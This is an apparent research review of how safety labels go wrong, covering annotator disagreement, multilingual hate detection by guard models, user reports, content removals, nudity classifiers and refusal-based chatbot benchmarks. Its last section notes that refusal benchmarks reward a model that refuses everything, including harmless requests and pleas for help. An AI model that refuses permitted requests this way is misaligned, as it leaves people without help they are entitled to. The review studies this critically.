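Much larger panels make it easier to separate disagreement from chance. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. All 123 US-based raters judged every conversation. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a rater's verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any of them.

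The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 judged conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

Google's safety experts also labeled the conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with them on 34%. For 30% of all conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". By the experts' standard, a majority vote would miss a lot of harm. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their labels largely record how the company understands its own policy. That policy covers things like promoting brands, which few people would call harmful.

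Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the DICES ratings to study why people disagreed in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. For each rater, they trained a simple model whose rules predict "unsafe" when certain features occur together, such as a false claim by the user and a chatbot reply that changes the subject. They then compared each rater's rules with rules learned from the expert labels.

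Some raters misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others thought that a chatbot should refuse or correct a harmful remark and that changing the subject was not enough. The policy was unclear on this point.

Groups also differed in ways that may reflect their values. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot gently changed the subject, Millennials were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe. Clearer instructions could resolve disagreements caused by misunderstanding but not those caused by different values, and a majority vote treats both as random error.

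Oesterling and colleagues first tested their method on language models acting as annotators, where the rules correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of labels. The results for human groups are less certain, because patterns in only 350 conversations could easily be due to chance. The researchers say they are not claiming that demographic identity causes differences in safety values, and that nobody should use such group findings to predict individual decisions.

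### Cultural differences

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and their countries, and found eight among 1,062 candidates. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about matters such as religion and tradition.

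In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone improved predictions even after accounting for demographics. But on average, cultural zone explained less than 5% of the remaining differences in how strict raters were.

Culture mattered more for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broader groups and looked for items that a majority would probably call unsafe in only one group. These made up roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets, or about 3% under a stricter threshold. The researchers treat such items as missed harm if a dataset leaves out the group that objects.

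Two of their examples show how much that assumes. One comment complained about the Roman Catholic Church and asked when it would "wise up". All five raters from traditional countries that value self-expression called it harmful, but none of the eight from secular ones did. Another comment praised Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular countries that value self-expression called it harmful, but only one of five from secular countries that put more weight on economic and physical security did. By this method, a dataset that leaves out the objectors' views misses harm to a church in the first case and to gay people in the second.

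### How well demographics predict individual ratings

Demographics sometimes help predict how a person will rate a post. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that demographics improved predictions of individual toxicity ratings by 10%, and by 22% when combined with survey answers. The survey asked about things like social media use and whether people saw online toxicity as a problem.

However, a model can make such gains by recognising individuals. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, including the DICES raters. Adding a person's age, gender, race and education helped a little if the model had seen other ratings by that person, but an arbitrary ID number helped much more. For new people, demographics made almost no difference. The model had mostly benefited from unusual combinations of traits,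 which identified people as an ID number would.

Groups can also look more different than they are if researchers treat every rating as independent evidence. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black annotators rated Reddit comments 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did, on a five-point scale. But the 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people, who gave about 50 each. A strict annotator therefore adds about 50 high ratings, and a few such people can make their whole group look strict.

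*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed this dataset and a hate speech dataset, allowing for each annotator's general strictness. No overall difference between demographic groups remained in either dataset, but some narrower patterns did. Older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. In the hate speech data, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. The statistical method pushes small effects towards zero, so small average differences could still exist.

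They also randomly split the 4,309 annotators of another dataset into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the patterns appeared in both. A second panel with the same mix of people could therefore produce noticeably different labels.

A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to any one person's judgement. In Sap and colleagues' larger study, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as 0.3 standard deviations more offensive than white participants did. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58% of the time. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) warns against it in models of annotators. So a panel can match the census on race, age and gender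 and still contain too many people who see nothing wrong with racist posts.

### If there is one fact to observe

Whether a label is biased depends on what the target harm is. All the African American raters and none of the control raters called the comment discussed earlier, about the race of a killer, toxic. People who hold that harm is a fact that annotators observe with error would conclude that one panel was wrong. For them, bias is error that adding more annotators would not average out.

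The average rating may be biased. Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose ratings are far from the average looks biased if the average counts as the truth, but may differ because they know more about the community involved.

The main difficulty is that reasonable people can understand a post and the instructions perfectly and still disagree about whether the post is offensive. It is hard to see what fact any of them has wrong. One reply is that the question was too vague and should be replaced with a narrower one, such as whether most Black readers of the site would feel insulted. That question has a true answer, even though it is about feelings. I think this reply works, but someone still has to choose which readers count and how many must feel insulted, and collecting more labels can't settle those choices.

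### If several answers are legitimate

Perspectivists hold that some questions have several valid answers. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) calls the approach "strong" when researchers keep all the labels for training or testing a model. On this view, the data should record that the two panels disagreed about the comment about the killer. A label is biased if it gives some perspectives too little weight, for instance because the developer recruited few people who hold them or because a vote discarded their labels. "Over-flagging" then has no meaning until someone specifies whose standard applies.

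This seems to leave no reason to reject a prejudiced rating, since a prejudiced rater also has a perspective. For example, one of the anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study was a joke about catching AIDS in Africa, and a rater could sincerely find it harmless.

Perspectivists can reply that they do recognise errors. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates valid differences in interpretation from mistakes caused by misunderstanding or inattention. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking annotators with examples on which no reasonable person would disagree. This deals with the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot, and with an annotator who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult, but not with the sincere bigot, who has understood the joke and the instructions. Excluding that person's rating requires a moral judgement about which perspectives are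 legitimate.

The line between the two approaches is also unclear in practice. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that researchers have no well-defined boundary between tasks with a single true answer and tasks without one.

### If the people targeted have special authority

Goyal and colleagues argue that the people likely to be targeted should determine the correct labels, because they are best equipped to judge. They may recognise attacks that outsiders miss, and they also suffer the consequences. On this view, the comment about the killer is toxic because the African American raters said so, and a label is biased if it differs from the judgement of the people targeted, even when everybody else agrees with the label.

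But those people often disagree, as the community annotators did about reclaimed slurs. Somebody also has to decide whom a post targets, and it is unclear, for example, whether a complaint about the Catholic Church targets Catholics. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that members of marginalized groups can be biased against their own communities, and that more research is needed on what to do when different pools of annotators disagree.

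One reply is that authority doesn't require unanimity. A group can vote, and its members still have the most at stake when the vote is close. This reply is more convincing if the group's authority comes from having the most to lose rather than from knowing more, since a close vote casts doubt on that knowledge. Relying on the group's votes also means more work for its members, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that collecting more labels from minority groups can burden them without giving them a better service in return.

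The view is harder to apply to over-flagging, because a wrongful flag harms the writer. When a post in AAE uses the word "bitch", AAE speakers have a stake in being able to talk normally, women have a stake in not being abused, and some people belong to both groups. Even for posts that target nobody, it matters who has the authority to judge. Sap and colleagues found that Black and white annotators rated AAE similarly. If the authority belongs to Black people in general, this finding counts against the claim that white annotators' ratings are biased. If it belongs to people who speak AAE, the finding is much weaker evidence against that claim, because race is a poor guide to who speaks AAE.

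## Which harms do safety labels miss?

A post can attack a group without using a slur, a swear word or an open insult. Researchers call this implicit hate. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, gives an example that translates as "Nowadays everyone is a leader". The words don't look hateful, so an annotator who doesn't know what the writer is commenting on would probably label the sentence harmless.

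### Hate without marked words

Many dataset makers collect examples by searching for slurs, which misses hate speech that contains none. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes a model with a separate component for implicit hate. According to the paper, the component probably learned little about implicit hate, because its hateful training examples also came from a search for slurs. Most datasets don't label implicit hate. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* (2023) reports a database search that found only four that do.

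Annotators also struggle with the posts that do reach them. *Latent Hatred* (2021) used three trained research assistants to sort 4,909 tweets labeled as implicit hate into finer categories, because the distinctions proved too subtle for Mechanical Turk workers. The assistants reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.61, and later 0.55). They also rejected about 15% of the tweets as not hateful, so labels for implicit hate can overstate harm too.

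Training seems to help annotators with implicit hate. The annotators for *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) had at least four weeks of training and a detailed codebook, and they agreed more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate. This may be because the codebook explained implicit hate at greater length, or because it is hard to tell a hateful slur from a reclaimed one.

Overall scores can hide a model's failure to catch implicit hate, which is often a small share of a dataset. In *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, implicit hate makes up 7% of the hateful posts but about 31% of those that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model missed. If the test posts had the same mix, the model was about six times as likely to miss an implicit post as an explicit one. The ratio was about four for GPT-5, but GPT-5 also flagged harmless metaphors as hate.

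### A test in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of how five openly available systems handle implicit hate and harmless posts that resemble hate. The English cases came from HateCheck. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains similar cases in the other ten languages. Native-speaking experts adapted these cases from the English ones instead of translating them literally.

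One set contained 138 to 145 examples of implicit hate per language. The other contained 882 to 973 harmless look-alikes, such as posts that quote hate to condemn it, mention a group neutrally or swear without malice. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models. The guard models were two versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of model size), and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

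The table separates Arabic and Hindi from the other nine languages: English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish. The Hindi cases use Latin letters, as people often do when writing Hindi online.

| System | Hate missed: nine languages | Hate missed: Arabic | Hate missed: Hindi | Look-alikes flagged: nine languages | Look-alikes flagged: Arabic | Look-alikes flagged: Hindi |
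|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 54–85% | 100% | 100% | 14–53% | 4% | 0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 19–54% | 52% | 19% | 39–62% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15–42% | 50% | 72% | 40–50% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9–24% | 63% | 77% | 23–31% | 29% | 20% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 1–6% | 16% | 40% | 59–65% | 69% | 57% |

PolyGuard caught nearly all the implicit hate in the nine languages, but it also flagged around 60% of the harmless look-alike posts. In English, the word list flagged 53% of the look-alikes and only 39% of the implicit hate.

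To separate accuracy from strictness, Sabadin and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how often a system gives a random hateful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of native-speaking annotators, which averages the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that an annotator labels correctly. (The word list gives no scores, so they used balanced accuracy for it too.)

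In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the annotators. The best result was PolyGuard's 0.87 in English, where annotators scored 0.99. Three of the four exceptions were in French, but the French annotators also over-flagged, labeling 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful.

### Why some languages get less protection

The kind of error the word list made in each language depended on how many words it matched. It matched few in the Arabic cases, so it flagged hardly any harmless posts but caught no implicit hate. Across the eleven languages, the list tended to miss less implicit hate where it flagged more harmless look-alikes (a correlation of −0.91). When the researchers added back the common words they had filtered out, the list missed 46% of English hate instead of 61%, but it flagged 70% of the look-alikes.

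The classifier had a similar trade-off because of its calibration, meaning where its scores fell relative to the flagging threshold. The threshold was 0.5 in both languages, but harmless look-alikes typically scored 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The classifier therefore missed more hate in French (54%, against 25% in Portuguese) and flagged more look-alikes in Portuguese (58%, against 42% in French).

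The guard models didn't show this trade-off, but the gap between languages was wider for the larger ones. Average discrimination in the nine languages rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew from 0.20 for the smallest model to 0.29 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

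The unfamiliar script probably explains some of the trouble with Hindi, but not the results for Arabic, which was in its own script. The toxicity classifier also did better on the Hindi cases (0.64) than any guard model. The cases were readable, since native speakers scored 0.92 in Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic.

These results need some caution. The researchers have ties to a moderation company, and developers built the guard models to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Qwen3Guard also has a middle verdict, "controversial", which the test counted as not flagged. Counting it as flagged would have caught more hate, but the smaller model would then have flagged 78% to 85% of the look-alikes in ten languages.

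The look-alikes also aren't exact pairs of the hateful cases. The discrimination scores compare implicit hate with things like swearing and counter-speech, so they don't measure how a system treats two uses of the same sentence. The cases differ between languages, and with so few templates in each, chance can produce large gaps. Still, the 8-billion-parameter model missed 55 percentage points more implicit hate in Arabic than in English, well above the largest gap expected by chance among the ten languages other than Hindi, which was about 20 points.

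### What native speakers' datasets add

An earlier multilingual model made the opposite error in the same two languages, Arabic and Hindi. Röttger and colleagues trained it on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It caught 75% of the implicit hate in Arabic and 85% in Hindi, but it also flagged 90% of the Arabic posts and 83% of the Hindi posts that quoted hate to condemn it. So a platform that changes its software could replace over-flagging with missed harm for the same speakers. Script can also contribute to either error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the developers of another guard model, describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score.

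Mixed-language text is another weak spot. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) reports that every model it tested did very poorly on its multilingual cases, which use Hindi as the base language. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, but none designed for mixtures such as "Taglish" (Tagalog and English), although people in the region often mix languages to evade moderation. Its results do show the value of covering a language in training. Pangea, a model whose original training left out Tagalog, had an F1 score of 54 in that language, which rose to 68 after further training that included 5,000 labeled Tagalog tweets.

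For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages, and needed local knowledge even to find the tweets. "Aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Because of such words, most of the Hausa tweets in their pilot sample were harmless. They also note documented cases in the Global South of platforms failing to moderate and of censorship based on keywords taken out of context.

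Some of these datasets contain very few hateful tweets. The Yorùbá one has 150, and a model trained on it had an F1 score of 84 for abusive tweets but only 7 for hateful ones. The researchers also relied heavily on keywords and known accounts to collect tweets, so the datasets probably contain less implicit hate than a random sample of hateful tweets would.

For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled tweets at random rather than by keyword. They took 20,000 tweets from a single day in 2022 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labeled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful. The researchers scored publicly available models by average precision, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the others. The best models averaged 23% for the European languages and 9% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish.

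Models did better where existing datasets covered the same targets that people attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76. Surprisingly, they didn't do better where more labeled data existed. This evidence is far from conclusive, because it covers only twelve languages and countries, and average precision also tends to be higher where hate is more common. But it suggests that labeling more of the same kinds of posts may not close the gaps.

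Political hate was the main omission from the datasets, partly because definitions of hate differ. HateDay counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but HateCheck's definition doesn't count political groups as protected. A model trained on labels that follow HateCheck's definition would, by design, not flag that post.

### Grooming and scams

Labeling messages one at a time can miss some harms. An adult who grooms a child for abuse may use mostly praise, small talk and questions about the child's day. A request for secrecy may be the clearest sign, but whether it is harmful depends on who sends it.

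*Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly labeled whole chats as grooming or not, which does little to help prevent grooming. Many of the chats come from stings in which adults pose as children, and *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025) warns that these chats may not reflect how offenders talk to real victims. A decoy, for instance, has a reason to keep the conversation going.

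Scams also develop over many messages. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tested a detector on 128 scam conversations. The detector caught 25% of them when it classified messages one at a time and 98% when it followed the whole conversation.

They also wrote 76 harmless conversations that open like scams, for example with a text to a wrong number or a relative asking for money. The detector flagged 6.6% of these, compared with 2.7% of 150 ordinary conversations, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. This is close to a paired test, but the harmless conversations aren't each paired with a scam that has the same wording, and the study doesn't compare languages.

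Untrained people would not necessarily provide better labels. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 participants to judge 12 conversations. Participants identified scams 74% of the time but identified harmless conversations as safe only 50% of the time, with "not sure" counted as wrong.

### Do over-flagging and missed harm share one cause?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that both errors come from judging a message by its wording rather than by what it does. This fits some of the evidence well. Their word list caught some implicit hate, largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false alarms. In HateDay, about a third of the 50 tweets that the best model ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful, probably because they contained the same swear words as hateful tweets.

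But a system that struggles to tell harmful text from harmless text isn't necessarily relying on wording. It might not understand Hindi written in Latin letters, or might have learned a different definition of harm. It might miss even a bluntly worded attack on a political party because nobody had labeled such attacks hateful. Prejudice is a separate cause, since annotators with racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts lower harm ratings.

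If the two errors had one cause, they should often affect the same communities. The clearest case in the eleven-language test is Arabic, where PolyGuard flagged the most look-alikes and missed more implicit hate than in any language except Hindi. But its over-flagging varied between languages no more than chance would produce, so only the missed hate clearly sets Arabic apart. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that most other evidence of over-flagging comes from varieties of English, and most evidence of missed harm comes from other languages.

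Judging by wording is therefore a plausible cause of both errors for slurs, counter-speech and implicit hate, but it may not be the only one.

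## Do user reports, image flags and refusal labels have the same fault?

Some safety labels come from events rather than from annotators reading posts. A user clicks "report", a moderator deletes a comment, an image tool returns a score or a chatbot declines a request, and somebody later counts that event as a sign of harm or safety. All of these labels are poor measures with systematic errors, but only some err more for one group of people than for another.

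### User reports

*TrollSpot* (2018) describes a system for finding malicious users in comment sections. It counts a comment as malicious if more than a set number of people have reported it, and a user as benign if none of their comments has passed that threshold. The threshold guards against accidental reports. But the rule for benign users treats a lack of reports as evidence of good behavior, even though most people don't report most of what they see.

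According to a 2023 figure from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, only 20% of internet users had reported the last piece of harmful content they came across (cited in Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025, *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*). The figure covers bystanders as well as victims, so it doesn't show how often victims don't report what they see.

Enock and colleagues ran five experiments with just over 300 Americans in each. Participants read 48 mock comments below a news story and flagged any they would normally report. Half the comments were abusive, such as a call to hang a party's supporters, and half were mildly critical. The table shows the share of comments that participants flagged when the target was their own side of a dispute and when it was the other side.

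| Dispute | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion (participants saw one target) | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion (participants saw both targets) | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

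People could clearly tell abuse from criticism, but they were more protective of their own side. They flagged abuse of their own side between 7% and 22% more often. The paper's abstract gives the bias as "between 17% and 63% more likely" because it compares odds rather than the share of abuse flagged.

This might roughly cancel out on a platform where the two sides are equally large, but not where one side dominates. Suppose 80% of a forum's readers are on one side of the abortion dispute, and everyone flags at the rates in the fourth row. About 63% of readers would flag abuse of the majority, and 56% would flag the same abuse of the minority. For mild criticism, the figures would be 4.2% and 1.8%. A label based on the number of reports would then miss more abuse of the minority and wrongly flag more criticism of the majority.

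People probably report less outside these experiments, because Enock and colleagues paid participants and told them to look for offensive comments. The side that showed the bias also varied. In the party politics experiment, for example, Republicans showed it but Democrats didn't.

Some people also file reports they know to be false. Meta (2021) announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*, Meta said the network had filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints. Requiring a minimum number of reports does not protect against coordinated false reporting.

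A more recent case involves copyright claims, which are not abuse labels but can be misused in the same way. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists' pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes people who announced takedowns in advance and then posted screenshots in celebration. One archivist was warned to remove certain posts or lose the whole page, and within two days about seven posts had received false claims. These cases show that organised false reporting happens and whom it targets, but not what share of all reports it makes up.

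Reports can work well as labels if somebody checks them. On Yahoo Answers, human inspectors verified each report, and *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content very likely broke the rules. But a dataset built from those reports would still miss any abuse that nobody reported.

### Past removals

A moderator's decision to remove a post can inherit bias in who reports what, even though it seems like a better label than a user's click. Moderators have to see a post before they can remove it, and Meta explained in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that for less severe violations it now relies more on someone reporting the post first. Meta also uses its reviewers' labels to train and refine its classifiers, according to *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)*.

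*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated how many rule-breaking comments moderators miss on Reddit. It covered eight rules that nearly all of the 97 most popular communities enforce, such as bans on personal attacks and bigotry. Classifiers trained on past removals picked out suspicious comments among those still online, and crowdworkers checked a sample of them. Moderators had removed about 5% of the violating comments in 2016–17 and 11% in December 2020.

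A developer who labeled every surviving comment "harmless" would therefore mislabel around nine in ten violations. The labels would still look accurate overall, because only about 4% of the comments still online in 2020 broke the rules.

Moderators were least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs, and most likely to remove pornography and bigotry. So removals may under-record abuse of women in particular. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the slur category mixes misogyny with general vulgarity, which some of the communities allow.

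Removals also include false positives. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Social Media Today. Meta counts a removal as correct if the post broke one of its rules, whether or not the post could have hurt anyone.

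### Nudity and "racy" scores

Image tools score pictures for nudity, pornography or "raciness" (how sexually suggestive a picture looks). The target harm is presumably people, especially children, seeing sexual images against their will.

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three openly available "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers on photographs of people from two standard collections. They treated all the photographs as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

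| Classifier | Web images: women | Web images: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The gap between women and men ranges from almost nothing to nearly 18 percentage points. Leu and colleagues found that most of the women in the misclassified pictures were doing things like playing sports, eating or posing for a camera, though part of the gap could still arise because web images of women are more suggestive on average. They also mapped which parts of an image influenced the classification. In one picture, the CLIP-classifier responded mainly to a woman's face, although the man beside her was wearing much less.

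All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. On web images, the CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of darker-skinned people. The collections contain about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people, so the rates for darker-skinned people are less certain.

CLIP-distance also flagged images of sausages, bananas and doughnuts. These mistakes aren't biased against anyone. A classifier can be very inaccurate without making more errors for one group than another, and CLIP-distance had almost no gender gap on everyday scenes.

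Artists have a similar problem. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, obtained 143 artworks depicting nudity that online platforms had censored. They ran three other classifiers on these works, as well as on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
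|---|---|---|---|
| Censored art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| WikiArt nudes, women | 8.3% | 35.0% | 7.7% |
| WikiArt nudes, men | 5.5% | 35.7% | 4.5% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed 28% of the pornography, so it may be more lenient and no better at telling the two apart. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged women significantly more often than men, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at similar rates. Riccio and colleagues counted all artistic nudes as safe. They admit this is a simplification, because some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography.

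These are all open models, and platforms don't publish the ones they use. The best test of commercial tools is The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), for which two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through them. One was a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to do a breast examination. Google's tool gave it the highest possible score for raciness, Microsoft's gave an 82% confidence score that it was "explicitly sexual in nature", and Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity.

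Amazon's label might be accurate, in which case the mistake would be to use nudity as a proxy for harm. Microsoft's label is inaccurate, since a medical demonstration isn't sexual.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, also photographed himself. Microsoft's raciness score was below 22% when he was bare-chested, 97% when he put on a bra, and 99% when the bra was next to him. This is a good matched test because only an item of women's clothing changes. But the journalists picked the pictures, and the article gives no error rates. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer said the company's initial checks did not suggest more false positives for women.

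Five of the six open classifiers in the two studies flagged images of women more often than images of men in at least one collection, so the direction of the error is fairly clear. Its size varies too much between tools to give one number. Neither study measured missed harm by gender, so it is unknown whether the tools miss more harmful images of women or of men.

### "Shaheed" as a sign of extremism

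Meta keeps a private list of people and organisations it considers dangerous, based partly on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. For years it removed any post that called a listed person "shaheed", an Arabic word that Meta translated as "martyr" and treated as praise. It did so even when the post reported on, condemned or neutrally discussed the person. Meta told the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, that the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

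In March 2024, the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* called for an end to this blanket rule. "Shaheed" can express approval of a terrorist, but people also use it for soldiers, accident victims and civilians killed in attacks. It is also a given name and a surname. Under the rule, Meta would remove a resident's post complaining about potholes on a road named after a listed "shaheed".

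The Board describes two kinds of over-flagging. The potholes complaint breaks the rule as written, so a moderator who removes it has applied the label correctly, but the label measures the wrong thing. A post that calls a relative "shaheed" while condemning the listed terrorists who killed him breaks no rule, but a moderator or classifier that has learned to react to the word may remove it anyway. Better training for moderators would help only with the second kind.

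The errors mostly affect speakers of Arabic and of the many languages that have borrowed the word, so they are group-dependent. Meta conceded that it might be over-enforcing on "significant amounts of speech", particularly among Arabic speakers.

However, there is no error rate. The Board commissioned a review of more than 12,000 public posts after the Hamas attacks of October 2023, and only two supported Hamas. This evidence is limited because the reviewers couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed, which matter most for judging the rule. Nearly all the posts they did see described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person, so the rule didn't apply to them.

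Several groups, including organisations that combat antisemitism, warned the Board that a looser rule could help terrorists recruit or encourage violence against Jewish people. The Board accepted that individual cases link a desire for martyrdom to violent acts, but it found no research showing that use of the word causes violence, and noted that Meta would still ban glorification of terrorists. The Board recommended removing posts that call a listed person "shaheed" only if they break another rule or contain one of three signals: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

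Meta had proposed six signals and was reluctant to drop three of them. It tested the Board's version on real posts from the main markets where people use the word, and in July 2024 committed to adopting it in full. Meta said initial results indicated that the three remaining signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, but it did not publish the numbers.

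Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that after the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing "shaheed" among posts with over 50,000 views. The increase fits with less over-flagging, but news events can also change how often people use the word. The figure doesn't show how many of the extra posts praised terrorists, so we can't tell how much missed harm the change added, if any. Checking that would require labeling a sample of surviving and removed posts in several languages. Meta has said it doesn't expect to share accuracy figures for this policy by language or region.

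### Names of groups

A toxicity tool can also rate text as toxic because it names a group. Park and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love fuhrer" only 3%. Such a tool will over-flag people who talk about their own community and miss some of the people who hate that community.

Two examples can't establish a rate. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, and it is harder to say whether newer tools have the same fault. The eleven-language test by Sabadin and colleagues doesn't answer that question, because its totals for harmless posts that resemble harmful ones combine neutral mentions of groups with other kinds of post.

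### Refusals and judge models

Developers often test a language model by sending it harmful requests. They either count each refusal as safe and each reply as unsafe, or use a second model, called the judge, to label replies as harmful or harmless. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% rely mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harms.

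A refusal rate can understate or overstate the harm a model does. If every request in the test is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, however many harmless requests it would also refuse. Refusing can also do harm, such as when a suicidal teenager asks for help. And a model that answers a harmful request with useless or cautionary text fails the test, even though it hasn't helped anyone do harm.

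Request labels can also be crude. The review cites work in which prompts under the heading "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct clusters, including practical planning and fictional role-play. Some benign prompts also led to harmful replies. A test that treats every prompt under a heading as equally dangerous will miss these differences.

Even a perfectly recorded refusal rate doesn't measure how much harmful content people receive, because some requests are far more common than others. The review suggests multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, using request frequencies from a collection of real conversations. (The last column follows the review's formula, since its own printed results for violence and sexual content do not.)

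| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The model is about three times as likely to let through a request for sexual content as one for hate. But people make far more requests for sexual content, so it lets through an estimated 130 times as many of them. This estimate assumes that people's real requests are as easy to refuse as the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity, and one reply that helps someone hurt themselves may matter more than thousands of explicit stories.

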